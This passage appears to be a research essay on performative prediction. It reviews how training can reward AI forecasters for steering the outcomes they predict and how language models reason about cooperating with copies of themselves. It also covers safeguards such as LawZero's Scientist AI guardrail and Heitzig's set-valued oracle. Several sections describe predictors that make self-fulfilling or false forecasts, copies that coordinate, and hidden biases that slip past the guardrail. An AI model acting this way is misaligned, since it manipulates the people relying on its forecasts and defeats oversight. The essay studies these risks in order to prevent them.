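Hudson and Treutlein list other aims that fit historical records equally well. A model might aim to maximize its total accuracy over every question it will ever answer, which would favor attracting many easy questions. A model that aimed to minimize its total error would do better if people stopped asking questions. One that aimed for its forecasts to look right in hindsight would help make them come true if it later got the chance.

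*Conditioning Predictive Models* concludes that if people know only that a model was trained on a prediction task, they can't safely do anything with it, because it could behave in any way in new situations.

Adding other people's forecasts to the records doesn't solve this. A model can learn from old newspapers how drivers and depositors react to what they read, and so estimate f. But it needs f to find both the honest forecast of 40% and the false forecast of 0%.

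Hudson and Treutlein give one reason to think training may favour predictors that simply report their probability estimates. Every predictor has to estimate probabilities, but one that exploits its influence must also compare the scores that different reports would receive, and this extra step does not improve its score in training. The argument is plausible for a model that only makes forecasts, but less reassuring for one that has learned to plan for other tasks, since it already has the means to make the comparison.

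To learn more, developers have to train on forecasts made after the website starts publishing, whether people read them or a random device hides them.

### Stable and optimal forecasts

When a model trains on data that its own forecasts have affected, there are two targets it could reach. Perdomo and colleagues defined both in 2020. Let L(p, q) be the expected loss of a forecast p when the true chance is q. A forecast p* is performatively stable if no other forecast would have done better on the data that p* led to:

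L(p*, f(p*)) ≤ L(p, f(p*)) for every p

It is performatively optimal if no other forecast would do better once people had reacted to that other forecast:

L(p*, f(p*)) ≤ L(p, f(p)) for every p

Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the stable forecasts under a strictly proper scoring rule are exactly the fixed points. In the petrol example, f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, so the stable forecast is 40% and the optimal one is 0%.

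Retraining each month on the latest shortage rate leads to the stable forecast. If the website's first forecast is 80%, the next ones are 60%, 50%, 45% and 42.5%, getting closer to 40% each time.

Developers more often train models by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves a forecast a small step in the direction that reduces its loss. The result depends on whether the calculation of that direction includes people's reactions. If it treats the outcome as given, the slope of the expected quadratic loss is

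2(p − f(p))
= p − 0.4

This is zero at 40%, so the forecast settles there. If the calculation also includes the effect of p on f(p), it adds another term:

2(p − f(p)) + f′(p) × (1 − 2p)
= (p − 0.4) + (0.5 − p)
= 0.1

The slope is now positive everywhere, so every step lowers the forecast until it reaches 0%. In the table, each step is one-tenth of the slope.

| Steps | Reactions left out | Reactions included |
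|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 49% | 49% |
| 10 | 43.5% | 40% |
| 50 | 40.1% | 0% |

The two methods start with the same step and end up 40 points apart.

Blocking the gradient means leaving drivers' reactions to a prediction out of the gradient calculation. Training on real outcomes does this automatically, because the software receives only a record of whether a shortage happened and has no formula for how drivers responded. A developer who trained the model against a simulation of drivers might have such a formula, and would then have to block the gradient deliberately.

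However, training can exploit people's reactions without a formula for them. Suppose the website announces 35% on some weekends and 45% on others, and keeps whichever forecast has the lower average loss. The losses are 0.235 and 0.245, so it keeps 35%. If it then tries 25%, the loss is lower still, and the search ends at 0%. Trial and error leads there because the measured losses include the effect of each forecast on drivers.

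### Retraining in deployed systems

Retraining is also the main way developers deal with performative prediction in practice, according to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on the subject. One of its examples is a bank that charges applicants a higher interest rate when its model predicts they will default. The higher payments can cause the default. The bank's later data may also leave out everyone it refused, so it never finds out which of them would have repaid.

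Two of their other examples come from hospitals. Some hospitals use models to predict which patients will have to return soon after going home, and give those patients extra follow-up care. Say that 30% of a group would return without this care, but only 10% return with it. A model retrained on records of patients who received the care predicts 10%, so the hospital stops the care, and 30% return again. If the hospital keeps retraining, the forecasts may keep alternating between 10% and 30%.

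Models that predict whether a patient will die can have the opposite problem. Suppose that 70 of 100 similar patients would die with full treatment. A model gives each a 90% chance of dying, so doctors withdraw life-saving treatment and all 100 die. Judged by these deaths, the model seems to have slightly underestimated the risk, so retraining raises its forecast to 100%. That forecast is performatively stable, so further retraining leaves it unchanged, even though 30 of every 100 such patients would survive with full treatment.

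The doctors' reactions and the retraining are enough to make the forecast come true, even if the models don't choose forecasts for their effects. Such cases are therefore evidence that forecasts influence outcomes, but not that models choose them for that influence.

### Which training methods reward influence?

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether different training methods would lead small learning programs to change their own future data. In their simple tests, a program could improve its later results by doing worse at first.

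In one test, a program repeatedly predicts two numbers that vary around zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number stops varying in the next round. Predicting slightly more than 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the second number. This lowers the total expected error over the two rounds if the first number's variance is greater than that.

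The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a program plays against its own previous move:

| | It cooperated last round | It defected last round |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate now | 0 | −1 |
| Defect now | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round, but a program that always cooperates averages 0 per round and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues rewarded the programs only for the current round, so they wanted the programs to defect, just as Xu and Hubinger wanted their agents to press the button.

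With ordinary training, the programs almost always behaved as intended in both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which regularly replaces the worst 20% of a group of programs with copies of the best 20%. Many programs now made the inaccurate prediction or cooperated, especially when the groups were large and the replacements frequent. The scoring hadn't changed, but programs that had improved their own situation had higher scores when the method compared programs, so it copied them.

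Some programs cooperated even when replacements happened after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the method picked up a correlation. A program that cooperates now probably cooperated last round too, so it tends to get a better reward. An agent following EDT would reason this way, but here selection produced the same result without any program reasoning about the correlation.

To check this explanation, they tried Q-learning, in which a program keeps a running estimate of each action's reward and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. The program used no population and counted only the current reward, but in three of five runs it still cooperated 80–90% of the time. While it cooperates, an occasional random defection earns 0.5, which raises its estimate for defecting. If it switches to defecting, it soon earns −0.5 each round, and cooperating again has the higher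 estimate.

One remedy was to rotate the programs through separate copies of the environment, so that each program's sacrifice benefited a different program. This brought the results of both tests close to those of ordinary training, although programs still cooperated up to 20% of the time with groups of ten and replacement after every round.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw visited less often. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy faster, but it also changed readers' interests more and the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. Among recommenders more than 60% accurate, those with population-based training had changed the readers more than equally accurate ones without it. Rotation didn't work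 well in this simulation.

The experiments used tiny programs in environments that made influence easy. But they show that a myopic reward isn't enough to make predictors ignore their own influence if developers then choose between models based on their results in use. Consequence-invariant training would have to exclude that kind of selection as well as direct rewards for influence.

### What language models say about Newcomb's problem

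The programs in these experiments had no views about decision theory, but language models learn from text that includes arguments about it. Any views they form could affect their forecasts, because predictors that treat their copies' choices as linked to their own can have a reason to publish false forecasts, even if each cares only about its current score.

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and several co-authors published a set of questions for language models about Newcomb-like problems. The current version, DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions, according to the research group Epoch AI. Of these, 407 have a correct answer. They ask, for example, what CDT recommends in a given case, and random guessing scores 40% on them. The other 130 ask about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it would recommend one-boxing.

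The main finding in 2024 was that models were more likely to one-box if they did better on the questions with correct answers and on general tests of ability. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* summarises that result and reports an informal test from early 2026, in which the major models took one box but smoked in the smoking lesion problem. ("Thirder" refers to an answer to an unrelated probability puzzle.) FDT recommends both one-boxing and smoking, though many defenders of EDT think that EDT does too.

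By August 2026, the best models rarely made mistakes on the questions that have a correct answer. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly. So when such a model favours one-boxing, it probably isn't because it has misunderstood CDT.

The attitude questions are less informative about which rival theory a model prefers. In the discussion below *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on Anthropic's report about its model Claude Opus 4.7, the benchmark's makers explain that EDT and FDT agree on almost all of the questions. When asked directly, Opus 4.7 says it doesn't endorse EDT. But FDT gives the same answer as EDT on 13 of the 17 questions where the model didn't fully agree with EDT, so a preference for FDT doesn't explain most of its disagreements.

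### What language models do with copies

A model that recommends cooperating with a copy might not cooperate when it plays. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine language models play a one-round prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100%, and collected ten answers at each level.

When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When they gave a similarity score, six of the nine models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%, often reasoning as a CDT follower would. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in seven answers out of ten at 80% similarity, its highest rate, but never cooperated at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at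 random.

Kundu and colleagues also studied the models' written reasoning, which mostly justified cooperation as the best way to increase the model's own payoff and rarely mentioned the total for both players. Many models treated the score as the probability that the other player would choose as they did. They usually assumed that the other player would otherwise defect, and occasionally that it would do the opposite of whatever they did.

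This assumption can change the decision. In the case of the two sisters with the leaking roof, suppose one sister thinks the other will copy her choice with probability b and otherwise won't pay. Paying is then worth 20b − 20(1 − b) and not paying is worth nothing, so she should pay if b is above 50%. If she instead thinks the other will do the opposite of her choice with probability 1 − b, she should pay only if b is above 75%.

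Some of the cooperation had little to do with real similarity. Three models sometimes cooperated when the instructions said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to scores that came from random noise. When models read another model's reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, they consistently rated it as very similar to their own.

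This suggests that telling a forecasting model about its copies may be enough to make it treat their choices as linked to its own. But in these games, cooperating was the obvious alternative to defecting. It is harder to work out that a series of false petrol forecasts would help the forecaster's successors, and none of these tests asked models to make forecasts that affected later forecasts.

### Training can change a model's decision theory

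*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes how researchers used reinforcement learning (RL) to train Kimi K2.6, one of the six cooperative models, on such games. Before training, when Kimi rejected CDT, it mostly favoured FDT or similar theories. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT all 100 times they were asked.

The researchers gave Kimi 32 descriptions of a prisoner's dilemma against another instance of itself. Each instance earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 2 and the other loses 1. Kimi answered each description 16 times. The researchers graded each answer by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced answers that scored above the average of the 16.

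Suppose eight of the 16 answers cooperate. Each cooperating answer faces seven cooperators and eight defectors, and averages (7 − 8)/15, or about −0.07. Each defecting answer faces eight cooperators and averages 16/15, or about 1.07. Training therefore reinforces defection, even though the answers would average 1 if they all cooperated and 0 if they all defected.

Population-based training had the opposite effect in the earlier experiment, where each program played against its own past, so programs that cooperated tended to meet cooperation. Here, all the answers in a group face nearly the same mix of opponents, so defecting always does better.

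After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 of its answers switched from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two switched the other way. It agreed that cooperating with a twin is irrational in 18 of 20 answers, up from none before training. But it still never agreed that LessWrong, an internet forum popular with supporters of FDT, recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma.

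Training a model on choices can change what it says about the decision theory behind them, although its answers also depend on how the question is worded. The researchers chose a setup that would make this effect easy to see, and they expect ordinary training with several agents to push models towards causal decision theory less strongly and less consistently.

A forecaster that moved towards CDT would be less likely to cooperate with its copies, but it wouldn't become consequence-blind, because it would still take drivers' reactions into account.

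### Rewarding a forecast with a later forecast

Arun's proposal for recursive forecasting shows how a training method can give even a myopic model a stake in events months away. The proposal addresses a problem that arises when developers can check only forecasts that resolve within, say, a month, and grade longer ones immediately by how convincing they look. The model may then learn to make accurate one-month forecasts but three-month forecasts that only look convincing.

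Recursive forecasting avoids this by scoring each month's forecast against the next month's, and only the last against the outcome. Arun likens this to temporal difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning. For the August forecast, its update is

new forecast = old forecast + α × (September's forecast − old forecast)

where α sets the size of the adjustment. The update treats September's forecast as given, just as a blocked gradient treats the outcome as given. But Arun's proposal is meant for a model that already seeks reward and knows how the developers will calculate it. Such a model can take its influence on September's forecast into account before it answers, whatever the update rule leaves out.

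Suppose the model forecasts in August, September and October whether petrol stations will run dry in November, and only the October forecast is public. If drivers react as before, the model's best-scoring forecast in October is 0%. It can predict this in August and September, so it forecasts 0% then too. Both earlier forecasts get perfect scores, although the chance of a shortage is 20%.

If the earlier forecasts are public too, each can help bring about the next. An August forecast that a bank will probably collapse may prompt some depositors to withdraw their money. In September, the model's input includes those withdrawals, and it forecasts a collapse again. The August forecast gets a high score because it matches the September one, long before anyone knows whether the bank will survive.

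In Arun's example, several AI companies ask a forecasting model whether their competitors will stay cautious about releasing new systems over the next six months. The model predicts that most will speed up. Each company then decides that it can't risk being the only slow one, so they all speed up and the forecast comes true. Arun thinks the problem would be much harder to deal with if the model could also take other actions between forecasts, but limiting it to forecasts could make it much less useful.

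The method can also magnify ordinary biases. Suppose the true chance of an event is 50%, and each of the model's forecasts is 4 percentage points higher than the next forecast or outcome justifies. The last forecast, in October, is then 54%, September's is 58% and August's is 62%. Training can correct this bias because every forecast misses its target by 4 points, whereas a forecast that makes itself come true leaves no error to correct.

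## Can a predictor forecast the effects of its answers without choosing among them?

A predictor that takes its readers' reactions into account can usually exploit them to improve its score. One that ignores those reactions, as under LCDT, publishes forecasts that the reactions then make wrong. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio helps to run, is developing a design called Scientist AI, meant to avoid both problems. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that a system can forecast the effects of its own answers without having any stake in them.

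The design has two main parts. The Predictor is a neural network that estimates how likely a statement is to be true, given a fixed set of records. The Scaffold is ordinary code that queries the Predictor and controls what is released. Most of the records state only who claimed what, so that the Predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) expect that if the internet filled up with pages claiming that the Earth is flat, the Predictor would learn more about the people who write such pages without necessarily coming to rate their claim as likely.

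### Answers as interventions

When a human forecaster announces a high risk of a petrol shortage, the announcement is evidence that the depots are nearly empty. But if a prankster types a high number into the website, that number is not evidence about the depots.

Bengio and colleagues train the Predictor to treat its released answer like the prankster's number. When it supposes do(answer = q), it may revise its estimates of later events, such as queues and shortages, but not of earlier ones, such as how much petrol reached the depots. Otherwise it might treat its high forecast as a sign that the depots were empty, and raise the forecast further.

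CDT treats any act this way. A two-boxer, for example, holds fixed what is already in the opaque box. Here the act is an announcement, and the drivers' reactions are among its effects.

Fornasiere and colleagues describe the questions that developers would ask in training, such as what the chance of a shortage would be if the answer were 0%, 20% or 40%. If f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the correct replies are 20%, 30% and 40%. Each question specifies the answer to suppose, so the Predictor only has to work out what would follow.

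Getting accurate replies is still an open problem. People release at most one answer to each question, so they never see what other answers would have caused. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small cases in which a prediction affects its own outcome and adding the results to the records.

### Training without rewards for consequences

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and must predict how Brazil will do. He can make sure he is right by predicting a defeat and then throwing the match. LawZero aims to leave a predictor with no reason to use such power over the outcome.

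Training is consequence-invariant if it never rewards or selects a predictor for the effects of its deployed answers. Developers therefore can't use reinforcement learning based on those effects or choose between versions of a model by their errors after release. They may still record what happened after a forecast and include it in the data for a later training run.

This is different from making a predictor consequence-blind:

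| Predictor | Does it forecast reactions to its own answer? | Does it gain from them? |
|---|---|---|
| Follows CDT and seeks a high score in use | Yes | Yes |
| Consequence-blind | No | No |
| Trained in a consequence-invariant way | Yes, when asked | Training never rewards it for them |

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. They consider every way of swapping possible futures that leaves the past and the initial probabilities unchanged, such as exchanging heads and tails for all coins tossed after training. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its swapped version alike, so it can't favour one future over another that was equally likely.

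In their example, a counter starts at zero and moves one step up or down each turn. If the Predictor announces a probability between 25% and 75% that the counter will move up, that becomes the true probability. The Predictor could therefore steer the counter towards +5 without ever giving a false forecast, by announcing 75% whenever the counter is below +5 and 25% whenever it is above.

Swapping up and down turns this into a predictor that steers towards −5. A predictor that the swap leaves unchanged can't steer towards +5 or −5. If it announces 75% at −3, it has to announce 25% at +3. But it could still steer towards zero, which is its own mirror image, so the definition excludes only some goals. Bengio and colleagues require the symmetry only of the training process, because a half-trained predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors. They admit that the requirement is hard to check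 from a system's behaviour.

### Who chooses between consistent answers?

If someone simply asks how likely a shortage is, the Predictor has to average over the answers that the Scaffold might release. If it assigned equal probability to every answer from 0% to 100%, it would reply 45%, and publishing 45% would make the chance of a shortage 42.5%.

The Scaffold therefore looks for an answer q that the Predictor would still give after taking the release of q into account:

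q = Q(shortage | do(answer = q))

Here Q is the Predictor's estimate. The solutions are the fixed points of the Predictor's estimate of the reaction function. So for petrol, the Scaffold releases 40%.

In the bank-run example, 10%, 60% and 90% all meet the condition. If the Predictor chose among them, it would be making a decision about the depositors for reasons nobody could inspect. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the Scaffold, which must follow explicit criteria that people can audit. One acceptable criterion is to prefer the answer with the lowest predicted harm, which here is 10%.

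Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a criterion that ignores consequences, such as picking the answer that commits least about the future. If that means the most uncertain answer, the Scaffold would announce 60%, which is much worse for the depositors. Although an audit can establish which criterion the Scaffold followed, people still have to choose one for it.

When no answer is consistent, the Scaffold can release the one that comes closest, but that answer can again be more harmful than a less accurate one. On the motorway where a jam has an 80% chance after any forecast below 50% and a 10% chance after any other, the closest whole percentage is 49%, which misses by 31 points. The Scaffold would therefore announce 49%, and the road would probably jam. Announcing 50% would miss by 40 points but would probably keep the road clear.

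Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold also uses the Predictor as a guardrail, comparing the risk of a specified harm if it releases the answer with the risk if it releases nothing. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the Scaffold withholds the figure.

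Bengio and colleagues measure the increase in risk in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Suppose there is a 10% chance of a bank run if nobody publishes a forecast, and the guardrail blocks any answer that raises the log-odds by 0.5 or more. Announcing 60% raises the log-odds by 2.6, so the guardrail blocks it. Announcing 10% leaves them unchanged.

This comparison assumes that saying nothing is the cautious option, which isn't true when the prediction is a storm warning. The guardrail would also allow each of ten releases that raised the log-odds of a run by 0.4, even though together they could raise the chance of a run from 10% to about 86%. The safety argument therefore also depends on the assumption that a Predictor with ideal estimates would keep the total risk within an acceptable limit.

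### How strong is the safety argument?

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its answers would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set limit even with the guardrail in place. They sort all possible Predictors into bands according to how far they are from the training target, which is the set of probabilities that ideal reasoning from the records would give. Their main theorem is that

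chance of training a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. For example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor after training would be at most one in a million.

The proof is short, so the argument depends on whether R and C are small. The case for a small R is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. Suppose a chatbot could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 messages to each. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000 errors.

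Bengio and colleagues say this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independent errors. In practice, a network's errors are often correlated. A Predictor that underestimates one kind of manipulation may do so in all 10,000 messages. Bengio and colleagues reply that such broad errors would usually put a Predictor in a different band, further from the target. But they acknowledge that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the dangerous errors hardly affected the training loss.

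The reason to expect a small C is that nothing in consequence-invariant training guides it towards dangerous Predictors. Training could still favour them by accident, if they shared some feature that it rewards. Nobody can calculate C or R in practice. Researchers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the claim.

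One objection is that a goal can arise without anyone rewarding it, since many aims fit the same historical records. Bengio and colleagues answer that a network with such a goal would still have to make many coordinated errors to cause serious harm, so the bound applies whatever the goal's origin. They also have the system explain its estimates in plain-language statements whose probabilities must be consistent with one another, which should make a plan harder to hide. They concede that the network might contain beliefs it can't express this way.

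The bank example shows how little coordination might be necessary. Suppose a Predictor falsely claimed that any forecast below 90% would turn out too low, and that a run was about as likely without a forecast. The Scaffold would find only one consistent answer, 90%, and the guardrail would let it through. Depositors' reactions would then make a run 90% likely, so the published forecast would be accurate. The false estimates would concern announcements that nobody made, like the hospital predictor's forecast for care that patients never received. A single systematic bias would be enough to produce these estimates. Consequence-invariant training doesn't reward that bias, but the developers would have trouble detecting it.

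Bengio and colleagues limit their argument to harms that are unlikely to result from a single mistaken prediction, so it may not cover a bank run set off by one prediction. They also exclude deliberate misuse, honest mistakes from too little data or computing power, and the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

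### Answering with a set

Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to use any choice between fixed points to promote outcomes it prefers. He wants to remove that choice by having the oracle report a set of probabilities that a rule determines in advance. The oracle would still influence people, and he doesn't want to stop that, since they consult it in order to act on its answers.

In his start-up example, a forecast of 10%, 80% or 90% would each be correct if the oracle announced it. The oracle could instead report a set of probabilities that will include the actual chance of success once people have heard the report. But the set containing only 10% and the set containing only 90% both meet this condition, so the oracle would still have to choose. The set of all probabilities from 0% to 100% also meets it, but is useless.

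Heitzig therefore asks for more. People who hear a set may settle on some part of it and act on that. A set is strongly self-consistent if it contains exactly the probabilities that can result when they do:

C = {f(C′) : C′ is a part of C}

Here f(C′) is the chance of success if people act as though the oracle had answered C′. The parts of C include C itself and the empty set, which stands for no answer.

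Suppose the start-up has a 40% chance of success if the oracle gives no answer. The set containing only 10% now fails, because its empty part leads to 40%. To find a set that passes, the oracle starts from the empty answer and keeps adding whatever each part of its current set would bring about:

| Step | New reactions | Set so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No answer leads to 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 40% leads to 31% | 31%, 40% |
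| 3 | 31% leads to 23%; 31% and 40% together lead to 27% | 23%, 27%, 31%, 40% |

Each step can only add numbers. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, there is a smallest strongly self-consistent set, called the least fixed point. If f is continuous, repeating the step and adding any limits the numbers approach produces the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains its own limits. This smallest set is unique, so the oracle has no choice to make.

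For the start-up, this set contains every number from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered numbers up to 40%. It doesn't contain 80% or 90%, because the process starts from 40%, and any single forecast between 10% and 80% leads to a chance of success lower than the one forecast.

A least fixed point exists even if people's reactions to forecasts change abruptly. For example, the chance of a motorway jam might be 80% if nobody publishes a forecast, 10% if the oracle announces 80%, and 80% if it announces 10%. If drivers who hear both numbers act on the average, 45%, the chance is 80%. The oracle can therefore truthfully report "10% or 80%", although no single number would be correct.

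### From the baseline to the fixed point

Scattered numbers are awkward to use, so Heitzig also considers an oracle that may report only intervals. He proves that, under two conditions, its answer runs from the chance without any answer to the fixed point that repeated forecasting would reach from there:

- The reaction to a single number changes continuously and never falls as the number rises.
- Announcing a range never leads to a chance outside the range of reactions to the individual numbers in it.

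The petrol example, with f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p and a 20% chance without a forecast, meets the first condition. We can't tell from the formula whether it meets the second, because the formula describes only how drivers react to a single number. If drivers who are given a range react only to its midpoint, or only to its highest number, the example meets the second condition too.

Repeated forecasting that starts at 20% approaches the fixed point of 40%, so the oracle reports 20–40%. If drivers act on the middle of that range, 30%, the chance of a shortage is 35%. If they act on any other number in the range, the chance is between 30% and 40%. The range includes the numbers between 20% and 30% only because an interval can't have gaps.

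Vague forecasts might also alarm drivers. Suppose drivers respond to the midpoint of the range, but each percentage point of width adds half a point to the chance of a shortage. Announcing 20–40% would then lead to a 45% chance, which is outside the range, so the second condition fails. The smallest interval that works is 20–60%.

### A precise answer or no choice

For petrol, the Scaffold would publish 40% and Heitzig's oracle would publish 20–40%. A driver who fills up early only when the risk is above 30% can decide what to do from the first forecast but not from the second.

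The start-up founder's case is a bigger problem for the interval version, which gives her 10–40% and so leaves out the possibility that a confident forecast would help her succeed. Heitzig also offers an "even-handed" version, which must include every single-number forecast that would come true, but its range of 10–90% is too wide to help her decide much.

A system that can't choose among its answers also can't choose the best one. If a bank run has a 30% chance without a forecast, the interval is 10–30%, but if it has a 70% chance, the interval is 70–90%. A Scaffold that minimizes harm would announce 10% in both cases, and the chance of a run would then be 10%. The audited choice is clearly better for the depositors if the Predictor's estimates are right and somebody has correctly specified the harm to avoid. A set is more attractive when people disagree about which outcome is best or don't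 trust whoever writes the criteria.

The two designs can also work together. Heitzig suggests that the Scaffold could use his rule to settle ties, although the Scaffold releases one number and his rule produces a set. He also suggests that the guardrail could use a range for the risk of harm and judge each answer by the highest value in that range. Both designs still need accurate estimates of how people would react to answers they never receive, which Heitzig lists as an open question.

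### What happens with copies?

When Bengio and colleagues calculate the harm from releasing one answer, they treat that answer as an intervention and leave the rule for answering every other question unchanged. The Predictor therefore doesn't take its answer as evidence about what its copies will answer, just as an agent following CDT wouldn't. In the petrol example where drivers take a week to react, the Predictor would have no reason to join a series of false forecasts of 0%.

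But this describes only how the Predictor should evaluate a hypothetical answer. A network that had acquired a goal might reason differently when deciding whether to be honest. Bengio and colleagues point out that the Predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes long plans harder. But copies that reason alike can cooperate without memory, so preventing such cooperation depends on the Predictor having no goals.

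Ignoring the link can also make the guardrail less safe. Suppose two newspapers use identical systems, and the chance of a bank run is 80% if both publish a warning and 10% otherwise. If each system assigns only a 2% chance to the other newspaper publishing, it calculates that publishing raises the risk from 10% to 11.4%. Both guardrails allow this increase, so both newspapers publish and the risk rises to 80%.

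Knowing more about each other doesn't straightforwardly help the two systems. A system that is sure its copy will publish withholds its own warning, but publishes if it is sure its copy will withhold. This is the same instability as in the Death in Damascus problem. A system that treated the two decisions as linked would compare the outcome if both publish with the outcome if neither does, and would withhold its warning. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of several interacting Predictors to future work.

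Heitzig's oracle also treats its report as an intervention. Suppose the oracle can't see last weekend's forecast but expects it was 40%. If drivers take a week to react, the oracle's own report can't affect this weekend's shortage, so it answers 40%. If it treated its report as evidence of what its predecessor reported, it would answer 20–40%. That answer would be needlessly vague, but the oracle still couldn't use the link between the two reports to pick an outcome, because the rule determines what it reports.
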